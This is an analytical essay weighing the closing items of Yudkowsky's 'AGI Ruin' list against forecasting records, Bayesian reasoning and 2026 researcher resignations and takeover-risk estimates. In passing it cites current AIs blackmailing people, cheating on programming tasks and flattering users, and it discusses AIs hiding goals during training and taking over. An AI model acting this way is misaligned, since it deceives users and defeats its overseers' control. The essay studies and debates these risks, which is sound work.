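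Every historical example comes from a world that survived, because nobody is left to write the history of one that didn't. The examples can help estimate how often surviving worlds lack a plan, at least for dangers like those in the examples, but not how doomed worlds behave.

### Civilizational inadequacy

Yudkowsky has a general theory of why societies behave this badly. In his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) he argues that a society can leave cheap and valuable improvements untouched for years, even when some people know about them. He describes three mechanisms:

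- The people who make a decision gain little by making it well.
- The people who make a decision can't get reliable information, although somebody else has it.
- Many people would have to change at once, and anyone who changes alone is worse off.

One of his examples concerns babies whose intestines can't absorb enough food. American hospitals fed them through a vein with a soybean oil fat that could badly damage their livers. A fish oil fat sold in Europe seemed much safer, but American regulators had not approved it. A regulator gets little credit for a baby who lives, parents can't easily judge medical research, and a doctor who departs from the standard treatment takes a personal risk. The regulators approved the fish oil product in 2018, the year after the book came out.

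The mechanisms fit alignment fairly well. A researcher who spends years on a hard problem may get nothing for it, a funder may not know whose advice to trust, and a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger says the book helps explain how humanity could do so badly on a new problem that its institutions weren't designed for. He also blames the slow spread of information. AGI sounds weird, so machine learning researchers who start to worry about it often keep quiet, and their colleagues go on believing that nobody serious is worried.

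This supports defending the closing items as an honest diagnosis. If people hide their fears because they worry about how they will sound, somebody has to be blunt, and Bensinger says he has come to favour being "way too blunt and candid". Even a DeepMind respondent who saw little other use for the list thought it could shock people into action.

The defence supports the diagnosis but not the forecast. A doctor may be right that smoking causes a patient's cough without knowing whether the patient will live. The theory of inadequacy even weakens the forecast in one way. If societies routinely fail at tasks like these, many surviving worlds must be inadequate too, unless the task is so hard that only exceptional worlds survive.

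### Whether the argument is circular

One member of the DeepMind team made a similar objection to item 43, writing that "you basically have to disagree if you have lower p(doom)" and that there was no real argument to respond to. ("P(doom)" means the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) On this view, Yudkowsky reads the field's behaviour as fatal only because he already thinks the problem is extremely hard.

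A small model shows how far this is true. Suppose that 10% of worlds are exceptionally competent and the rest are ordinary. If alignment is hard, half of the competent worlds survive, but only 1% of the ordinary ones. If it is easy, 99% of the competent worlds survive and 90% of the ordinary ones. Someone then looks at how the field behaves and learns that ours is an ordinary world:

| Belief about alignment | Chance of survival before looking | Chance after looking |
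|---|---|---|
| Certainly hard | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Equally likely to be hard or easy | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Certainly easy | 90.9% | 90.0% |

After seeing how the field behaves, a person who is sure that alignment is hard should multiply the odds of doom by about six, while a person who gives even odds that it is hard should multiply them by only 1.1. Their updates differ even though they have seen the same behaviour and agree completely about what competent worlds do.

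The argument is therefore not strictly circular, because even the first person learns something by looking at the field. But almost all of the pessimism in the final estimate comes from the belief that alignment is hard, and the field's behaviour does not support that belief. To persuade someone who doubts it, Yudkowsky has to go back to his technical items.

Yudkowsky has also treated disagreement among experts as a sign of doom. Bensinger quotes a conversation in which Aryeh Englander asked Yudkowsky how he could be so certain when Christiano, Shah and others had less pessimistic models. Yudkowsky answered that if people can't tell whether he or Christiano is right, that is a further reason to expect doom, because surviving worlds "don't look confused like that". He compared alignment to aiming a rocket, saying that someone unsure how rockets work shouldn't expect theirs to land in the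 right place half the time.

The rocket comparison is sound if survival requires hitting a small target, but Englander pointed out that some experts think it doesn't. Yudkowsky replied that every doomed world contains people who say it isn't doomed, so their existence can't reassure him. Bayes' rule supports him to the extent that such people would exist whether or not the world was doomed. By the same reasoning, predictions of disaster and confusion in the field are weak evidence of doom, because nearly every world that builds AGI will contain people who predict disaster, and most new fields are confused at first. Knowing which experts are optimistic and whether their reasons hold up would be more informative.

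### Becoming the veteran early

Item 37 does not have this difficulty because it requires no knowledge of other worlds. In it, Yudkowsky tells researchers to adopt the cynical veteran's view now, since they can already predict that experience would lead them to it.

This reasoning can be fairly precise when people have good records. Suppose an entrepreneur gives a new company an 80% chance of success, but only 30% of earlier entrepreneurs who said 80% succeeded. The entrepreneur should lower the estimate to about 30% now instead of waiting to be disappointed. Alignment has no such record, so people have to choose which older projects to compare it with. Christiano doubted that Yudkowsky's picture of bright-eyed optimism came from knowledge of the history of science or from research experience.

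Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky often moves from pessimism about solving a problem easily to pessimism about solving it at all. Veterans usually distinguish the two. An engineer who has built ten bridges may expect the eleventh to cost twice the estimate and open two years late, but still expects it to stand. Yudkowsky can answer that the engineer's confidence comes from earlier bridges, some of which fell down, and that nobody can practise like that on AGI. The disagreement then depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems, which the veteran's general cynicism can't settle.

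The only DeepMind respondent to comment on item 37 questioned whether people are too optimistic. This person thought humanity "seems pretty risk-averse generally", citing the US Food and Drug Administration, other regulators and overprotective parents.

Yudkowsky could agree about the FDA, since it had not approved the fish oil. His theory predicts too much caution in some places and too little in others. Officials are cautious when people would blame them for a visible harm, such as deaths from a drug they approved. Founders of AI companies face different incentives, and people who expect to fail seldom found companies. So humanity can be too cautious on the whole while the people building AGI are too optimistic. Caution elsewhere will help only if regulators or voters get a say before the first critical try.

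### The conduct of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies had produced some cynical veterans, and AI had not killed everyone. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and left the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers see the danger clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, which is the third mechanism in *Inadequate Equilibria*.

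Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it.

David Robinson left OpenAI in October after three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough" and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as its systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it keeps improving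 its safety measures.

Robinson's argument is close to item 37, but he bases it on failures that people survived, such as OpenAI's breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano was therefore right that people can learn from accidents before the first critical try. But Robinson learned from these failures that the companies are too optimistic, as Yudkowsky had said.

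On 8 October Bengio urged people who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies. If many do, later resignations will be weaker evidence of danger, because some people will have left in response to Bengio's appeal and not because of what they saw inside. The companies would also lose some of the staff most likely to look for flaws in their plans. Looking for such flaws is one of the things Yudkowsky expects key people to do in a world that survives.

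Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, two months after he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as warning there of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have as little chance as one person against the US military.

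Several of these events are weak evidence by themselves. If 500 people at AI companies worry about extinction, and each has a 1% chance of resigning with a public warning in any year, at least one will do so in 99.3% of years. Such resignations would be almost as common in a world that survives as in one that doesn't. Hubinger agrees with Coxon about the danger but stayed, so the decision to leave seems to depend on what a person thinks they can achieve by staying, as well as on how afraid they are.

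The warnings also share causes. Coxon, Robinson, Bengio, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton were all reacting to the same rapid progress and many of the same incidents. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Hinton saying at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Someone who treats the five warnings as independent signs will end up far too pessimistic.

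Christiano's warning should still count for more than most. Gibbs (2026) quotes him in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* as saying that recent events are "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". Yudkowsky would have predicted disaster in almost any version of 2026, but Christiano had rejected much of the 2022 list, so an outsider can learn more from his alarm about what has changed.

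In terms of Bayes' rule, this claim concerns P(sign | doom), not how likely the same events would be if people were going to cope. A world that survives might also have alarming accidents beforehand, since accidents could prompt people to act. If the warnings and accidents together are twice as likely before a disaster as before a narrow escape, a person who began the year at even odds should now put survival at 33%.

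They would also have to count signs of better conduct. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed a model release over safety concerns, and Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models at the end of November. Hubinger's statement is evidence both for and against survival. He confirmed that his company has no plan for superintelligence, but he is a senior researcher and said so in public, which is how Yudkowsky thinks people in surviving worlds behave.

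Christiano's estimates imply that conduct affects the odds of survival as well as indicating them. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 10% in the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% within three years if the companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). In a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If a takeover requires such an AI, the two one-year figures imply a roughly 30% chance that people would lose control of it once it exists.

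The estimate can improve because it depends on what companies do. *Have we already lost?* defines losing as the point after which doom is both likely and effectively outside people's control. Companies that are behaving badly but could still stop haven't reached that point, even if their behavior looks nothing like item 43's description of a surviving world.

Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still being developed, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Anthropic's pause doesn't do this, because it applies only to releases.

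## The charges of arrogance and unfalsifiability

Some critics dismiss the closing section of the 2022 list without weighing its claims, because they find it arrogant or think nothing could prove it wrong. By "arrogant" they may mean that Yudkowsky insults other researchers, that he discourages them from helping, or that he ranks himself above them without good evidence. Any one of these could be true without the others.

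Yudkowsky is openly insulting. In item 42, for example, he writes that other people lack "an internal voice of caution" and that most organisations have no plan because he hasn't taken the time to yell at them. This rudeness is also a practical problem, because he wants researchers to look for flaws in their own plans, and people who feel insulted tend to criticise whoever insulted them instead.

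Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that rudeness doesn't make a claim false, and that somebody has to be blunt when others are hiding their fears. He is also hard on himself. He writes that he never had the stamina to be a star researcher, and that he tried hard to replace himself before his health got worse. But he could have said bluntly that there was no plan and left out the claim that nobody else was capable of wanting one.

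The second charge is more serious. In item 41, Yudkowsky tells readers that studying his list can't make them core alignment researchers. Someone who believes him, and who learned about the difficulties from other people, has a reason to do something else. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel of GovAI worried more generally that excessive pessimism could make people anxious and alienated, and could make the community look cultish, so that it struggled to recruit and keep people. He had also come across the idea that Yudkowsky is virtually the only person who can think clearly about the risk.

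If item 38 is right and most newcomers would produce noise, then discouraging them does little harm, as long as those who leave are the ones who would have produced it. But a warning that almost nobody has the necessary talent will probably most discourage people who already doubt themselves, and the habit of doubting one's own work is close to what Yudkowsky is looking for.

The list also attracted people. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, posted that April, suggests that it mattered more to young people outside the San Francisco Bay Area than older members of the community would expect, because it was the first place they saw all the arguments together. Safety research has also grown enormously since 2022, though nobody has counted the people who read item 41 and gave up.

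### Ranking oneself above one's peers

Christiano made the third charge in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He said Yudkowsky had no record of showing his understanding in other ways, such as by completing technological projects or making good day-to-day predictions. Christiano thought Yudkowsky therefore had to support his intuitions with careful arguments or successful forecasts, though he didn't think the lack of a record disqualified him.

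Yudkowsky had already written a general answer to this kind of complaint in *Inadequate Equilibria*. The opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, is about when people should think they may be able to do something unusually well. He argues against what he calls modest epistemology, the practice of deferring to the majority or to apparent experts even when one thinks they are wrong.

One of his arguments is that nobody defers consistently. A friend who defended modesty still refused to defer to the majority of people, who believe in God. Anyone who makes such exceptions is still relying on their own judgement to decide when to defer.

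He also argues that a capable person shouldn't ignore good evidence just because a crank would feel equally confident. He says people can know they are awake even though dreamers don't know they are dreaming. One reader replied that they had once made this argument in a dream.

Yudkowsky wants people to ask whether the experts on a given question have good information and a reason to get it right, instead of deciding in advance to be humble or arrogant. His main example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was keeping money too tight. He wants people to check such judgements against what happens and change their minds in either direction. A critic of the book pointed out that Yudkowsky took his argument about the bank from a recognised authority, so he was choosing between experts more than overruling them.

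In *Living in an Inadequate World*, another chapter of the book, Yudkowsky warns that sloppy thinkers who use this approach will find a broken institution wherever they look, and he imagines one of them dismissing what physicists say about the Higgs boson. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky had himself wrongly predicted that physicists would be proved wrong about it.

Yudkowsky also describes a disagreement with Anna Salamon, who later ran a centre that teaches rationality. She wanted to improvise a class and try it on students as soon as possible. He trusted his judgement over hers partly because he had the more impressive record, but he was wrong. He uses the story to show that reputation is a poor guide to who is right. A reader thought they should both have asked an experienced teacher.

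*Book review* (2017), on *Inadequate Equilibria*, accepts that claims like Yudkowsky's are arrogant in a weak sense. If the average voter could see how to fix a broken institution, somebody would probably have fixed it, so anyone who claims to see how should have decent evidence of being above average.

Yudkowsky's case against modesty shows that he is entitled to disagree with famous scientists, but not that he is better than Christiano or Shah. They also broke the rule of modesty by taking AGI seriously when most scientists didn't. To rank himself above them, he needs evidence about them in particular.

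*In defence of epistemic modesty* suggests, as a compromise, separating what a person thinks by their own lights from what they think after allowing for other people's views. Someone might put a claim at 80% by their own lights but at 60% overall. The first number is usually more useful to publish, because readers can combine it with other people's without counting anyone's view twice. On this view, Yudkowsky can publish an extreme estimate without being arrogant, as long as readers know whether it already allows for other people's views. The compromise doesn't help with his claim that only one person could have written the list, since that is a judgement about everyone else.

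### Whether such a claim could sound modest

Yudkowsky would sound arrogant saying that only he can do this work even if it were true, so his sounding arrogant is weak evidence that he is wrong. It is not evidence that he is right either. Suppose that 1 field in 100 has a person who understands its main problem far better than everyone else and says so, and 20 in 100 have someone who wrongly says the same. A person who makes the claim then has about a 5% chance of being right. These percentages are invented, but most people would agree that mistaken claimants outnumber correct ones.

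In *Hero Licensing* (2017), an imaginary dialogue set in 2010, Yudkowsky argues that people may expect unusual success before they have the status to justify it. A stranger in a park questions him about the Harry Potter story he is writing, which later became very popular. But he wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he already knew the story had succeeded, and many writers in 2010 had similar expectations for stories that are now forgotten.

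A person in Yudkowsky's position could seem less arrogant by describing how he had tested the claim. For example, he could say that he had shown 30 alignment researchers a training scheme with a fatal flaw and none had noticed it within a week. Readers might still dislike the message, but they could check the evidence and repeat the test. In item 41 he relies on the silence of people he hadn't asked, and he posted his writing challenge only afterwards.

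### The forecasting record

Forecasts are another kind of evidence that other people can check, so Christiano had offered to test his against Yudkowsky's. He compared the two of them to mathematicians with opposite hunches about a theorem. Each hunch may come from long experience of proving similar theorems, but settling the matter takes a proof.

Garfinkel went through Yudkowsky's older forecasts and found several bad ones:

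- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement finding a deep insight and writing an AI that could then improve itself, with little need for computing power.

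The last of these looks very different from today's AI industry, with its enormous data centres. Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He acknowledged that he had picked the examples because they were bad, and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him.

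Ngo objected strongly. He thought most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim, often because they had no original insights. For people who break new ground, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He would correct Yudkowsky's estimates for overconfidence but still give his general outlook a lot of weight.

Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from having unusually accurate probabilities. Shah gave an example of why the probabilities matter. Preventing deadly pandemics helps only if AI doesn't kill everyone first, so someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should think prevention is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be. Someone who puts the risk below 50% should think it is worth more than half.

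The distinction matters for the closing section because its items depend on different abilities. Items 39 and 41 are about noticing dangers that other people miss, and Yudkowsky's record of doing so is impressive even if his dates were wrong. Item 43 is a forecast, so his old forecasts count against trusting it.

Garfinkel later admitted that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, but he stood by his view that Yudkowsky is biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also warned that a person can be early to an idea simply by being more confident than the evidence justifies. He thought the nanotechnology episode was especially relevant because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's present position. In both cases, Yudkowsky believed a new technology was about to kill everyone and talked as if only he could stop it.

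### The 2026 reevaluation

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* compares the technical items, and Christiano's reply to them, with four years of progress in AI. Its author still agreed with most of the list but was much less impressed by it. They thought many of Yudkowsky's points sound specific but depend on vague words such as "powerful" and "dangerous", so nobody can say which AI system would test them.

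They thought Christiano's predictions had matched events over the same four years much better. In 2022 he had expected AIs to take on large technical projects after training on smaller tasks with quick feedback, at first alongside many people. This fairly describes how companies trained and used AI agents in early 2026.

The author also thought item 8 had turned out to be wrong. In that item, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that is good at solving the problems people want solved will readily become good at solving ones they don't, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. The author replied that companies spend billions of dollars on training for particular skills, and that those skills improve much faster than others.

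A commenter answered that nobody can make a model much better at one thing without making it better in general. They added that companies have made AI especially good at programming and AI research, which are among the skills that people worried about AI would most like it to lack. Others sided with the author. The companies have probably measured how much training in programming improves a model's other skills, but outsiders in the discussion didn't have those measurements.

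Commenters also disputed Christiano's record. The post originally said that Yudkowsky was surrounded by people who had predicted the path of AI "pretty precisely". One commenter objected that this was basically just Christiano, and that his lead over Yudkowsky wasn't huge. Another replied that several people had shared Christiano's predictions at the time, and that they themselves would have made bad predictions if they had deferred to MIRI. The author changed the sentence to refer to some of the people Yudkowsky argues with.

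Christiano has had misses. He gave an AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, and AI systems did it in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two. If no AI had managed it, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1. Christiano had also expected a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. By April 2026, according to the commenter who had questioned his record, he put the chance of this at only 40%.

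On the whole, Christiano seems to have predicted the route better, but this no longer gives optimists much comfort, because he has recently warned about an AI takeover.

One of Yudkowsky's forecasts will soon be tested. In September 2022 he set up a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether, by the end of 2026, people will be able to look inside a language model and see a useful pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI researchers and cognitive scientists in 2006. He bet against this until the market price had fallen to 25%. But a "no" would be hard to interpret, because people might have failed to read the models, or the patterns inside them might have been familiar ones.

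### What "unfalsifiable" could mean

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made the best-known version of the charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. They argued that a theory about how training shapes an AI should also predict something about today's systems, and that a theory that doesn't is "functionally unfalsifiable". They didn't demand evidence from an actual superintelligence. They compared the book's method to theology because it reasons at length about an immensely powerful being that nobody has observed.

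Yudkowsky and Soares cite behaviour in current AIs, such as blackmailing people, cheating on programming tasks and flattering users, and say this is exactly what their theory of alien motives predicts. Barnett and colleagues answered that all of this is recognisably human behaviour, so it fits a theory of human-like motives better. Both explanations came after the behaviour. To test the theories, each side would have to name in advance something that it expects and the other doesn't.

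Barnett and colleagues also make two criticisms that seem incompatible. They say the theory makes no testable predictions, but also that it would most naturally predict that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If it does predict that, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because its makers kept training it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. But the comparison leaves out the training. People trust the coworker because they know a lot about why humans bake for each other, and they would be less reassured if the coworker faced being fired for not bringing cookies.

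Another common defence is that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the middle. Few people can guess a strong chess program's next move, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. That prediction is based on the huge number of games such programs have already won, and there is no record of how contests between humanity and a superintelligence end. A critic pointed out that people who forecast the climate of 2100 also make predictions about 2040, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before then.

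Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project objected to the word "unfalsifiable". He argued that a theory can be unfalsifiable only relative to a rival theory. If a pessimist and an optimist expect the same events until an AI can overpower humanity, neither theory can be tested before then. Kokotajlo also thought that people worried about AGI had made plenty of testable predictions relative to those who once said it wouldn't arrive in their lifetimes.

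This is a good reply to anyone who treats "unfalsifiable" as if it meant "false". *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a 2026 assessment of the Mechanize essay, makes a similar point even though its author is optimistic about alignment. It accepts that the arguments for doom are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but says this doesn't make them wrong. But the reply doesn't help Yudkowsky justify near certainty. If events so far fit both theories equally well, his confidence has to rest on the arguments alone.

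Some of these claims can't be tested at all, while others can be tested only by taking the risk. Nobody can observe whether worlds that survive AGI usually have written plans. People could build an AI able to overpower humanity and see whether current methods control it, but if the methods failed, nobody would be left to record the result. If they worked, Yudkowsky would have been badly wrong. Someone who had put the chance of disaster at 99% would lose credibility by a factor of 90 relative to someone who had put it at 10%, having given the good outcome a 1% chance rather than 90%.

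Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such estimates with the work of John Graunt, a merchant who in 1662 used London's parish records to work out that about 36 in 100 children died before age six. Anyone could repeat his calculation. An estimate of the chance of doom isn't based on such records, but it is still a forecast that could prove inaccurate.

### Testing items 38 to 43

Most of the closing section doesn't have this problem, because it is about researchers and institutions that people can observe now.

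| Item | What would count against it | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 38. The field makes no real progress and couldn't recognise it | Judges who disagree about alignment pick out the same results as progress, and those results hold up on much stronger AIs | No. Researchers often agree about proposals when they feel sure, but nobody has checked whether they are right |
| 39. People who needed someone else's argument are unlikely to do real alignment work | People who needed persuading go on to find or fix a lethal difficulty | Partly. Researchers who built on Yudkowsky's ideas have found new difficulties, but he disputes how central some of them are |
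| 40. Paying famous geniuses won't produce great alignment work | Several of them are paid to try, and some succeed | No. Nobody has tried it on the scale he describes |
| 41. Nobody else could have written the list | Someone else wrote a comparable document first | Partly. The ELK report came out six months earlier and has ten difficulties of a similar kind, but it is narrower |
| 42. There is no plan | A public plan answers the known objections, and the people who would carry it out have adopted it | No. Companies have published plans, but none meets both conditions |
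| 43. This is not what a surviving world looks like | Key people look for the flaws in their own plans | Partly. Hubinger and some others do. Nobody can check the claim about other worlds |

The charge of unfalsifiability is mostly wrong about these items, and some of the evidence already goes against Yudkowsky. The charge is stronger against how he and his supporters handle counterexamples. They can dismiss a newly identified difficulty as less central, or a proposed plan as a pretend one. Either answer may be correct in a given case, but a claim stops being testable if its defenders decide what counts only after seeing the evidence. Yudkowsky could prevent this by saying beforehand what he would accept.

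One commenter who had grown more pessimistic over the years did predict that the field would keep lacking a clear theory of alignment and keep agreeing on views without good enough reasons. The first prediction has come true so far, but Christiano would probably have made it too, so it does little to show which of them understands the problem better.

### From the researchers to the problem

If every criticism of the field were true, its failure to solve alignment would be only weak evidence that alignment is hard. Normally, when many capable people fail to solve a problem, their failure is good evidence that the problem is hard. An excellent field might fail to solve an easy problem 10% of the time and a hard one 95% of the time. Someone who starts with even odds and sees it fail should then be about 90% sure that the problem is hard. But a field that avoids the real problem and can't recognise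 progress might fail 90% of the time on an easy problem and 99% of the time on a hard one. Its failure should raise the same person's estimate only from 50% to about 52%.

Yudkowsky therefore can't get much support from both claims at once, because the more incompetent the field is, the less its failures reveal about the problem. Christiano similarly argued that society had put very little effort into alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. So he didn't think MIRI's failure to find a neat formula for corrigibility was much evidence that corrigibility can't work.

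A judgement about researchers can still affect how much people should trust them. If a field is bad at telling good work from bad, its assurance that a new AI is safe is weaker evidence, and a company that relies on that assurance takes a bigger risk than it thinks. This is a reason for caution whether alignment turns out to be hard or easy.

The same limit applies to judgements about Yudkowsky. His failed forecasts are a reason not to accept his probabilities on trust, but they don't make it easier to align an AI. To find out whether a reward signal can be made safe, or whether an AI will hide its goals during training, people have to look at the technical arguments and experiments, regardless of who proposed them or how rude that person was.
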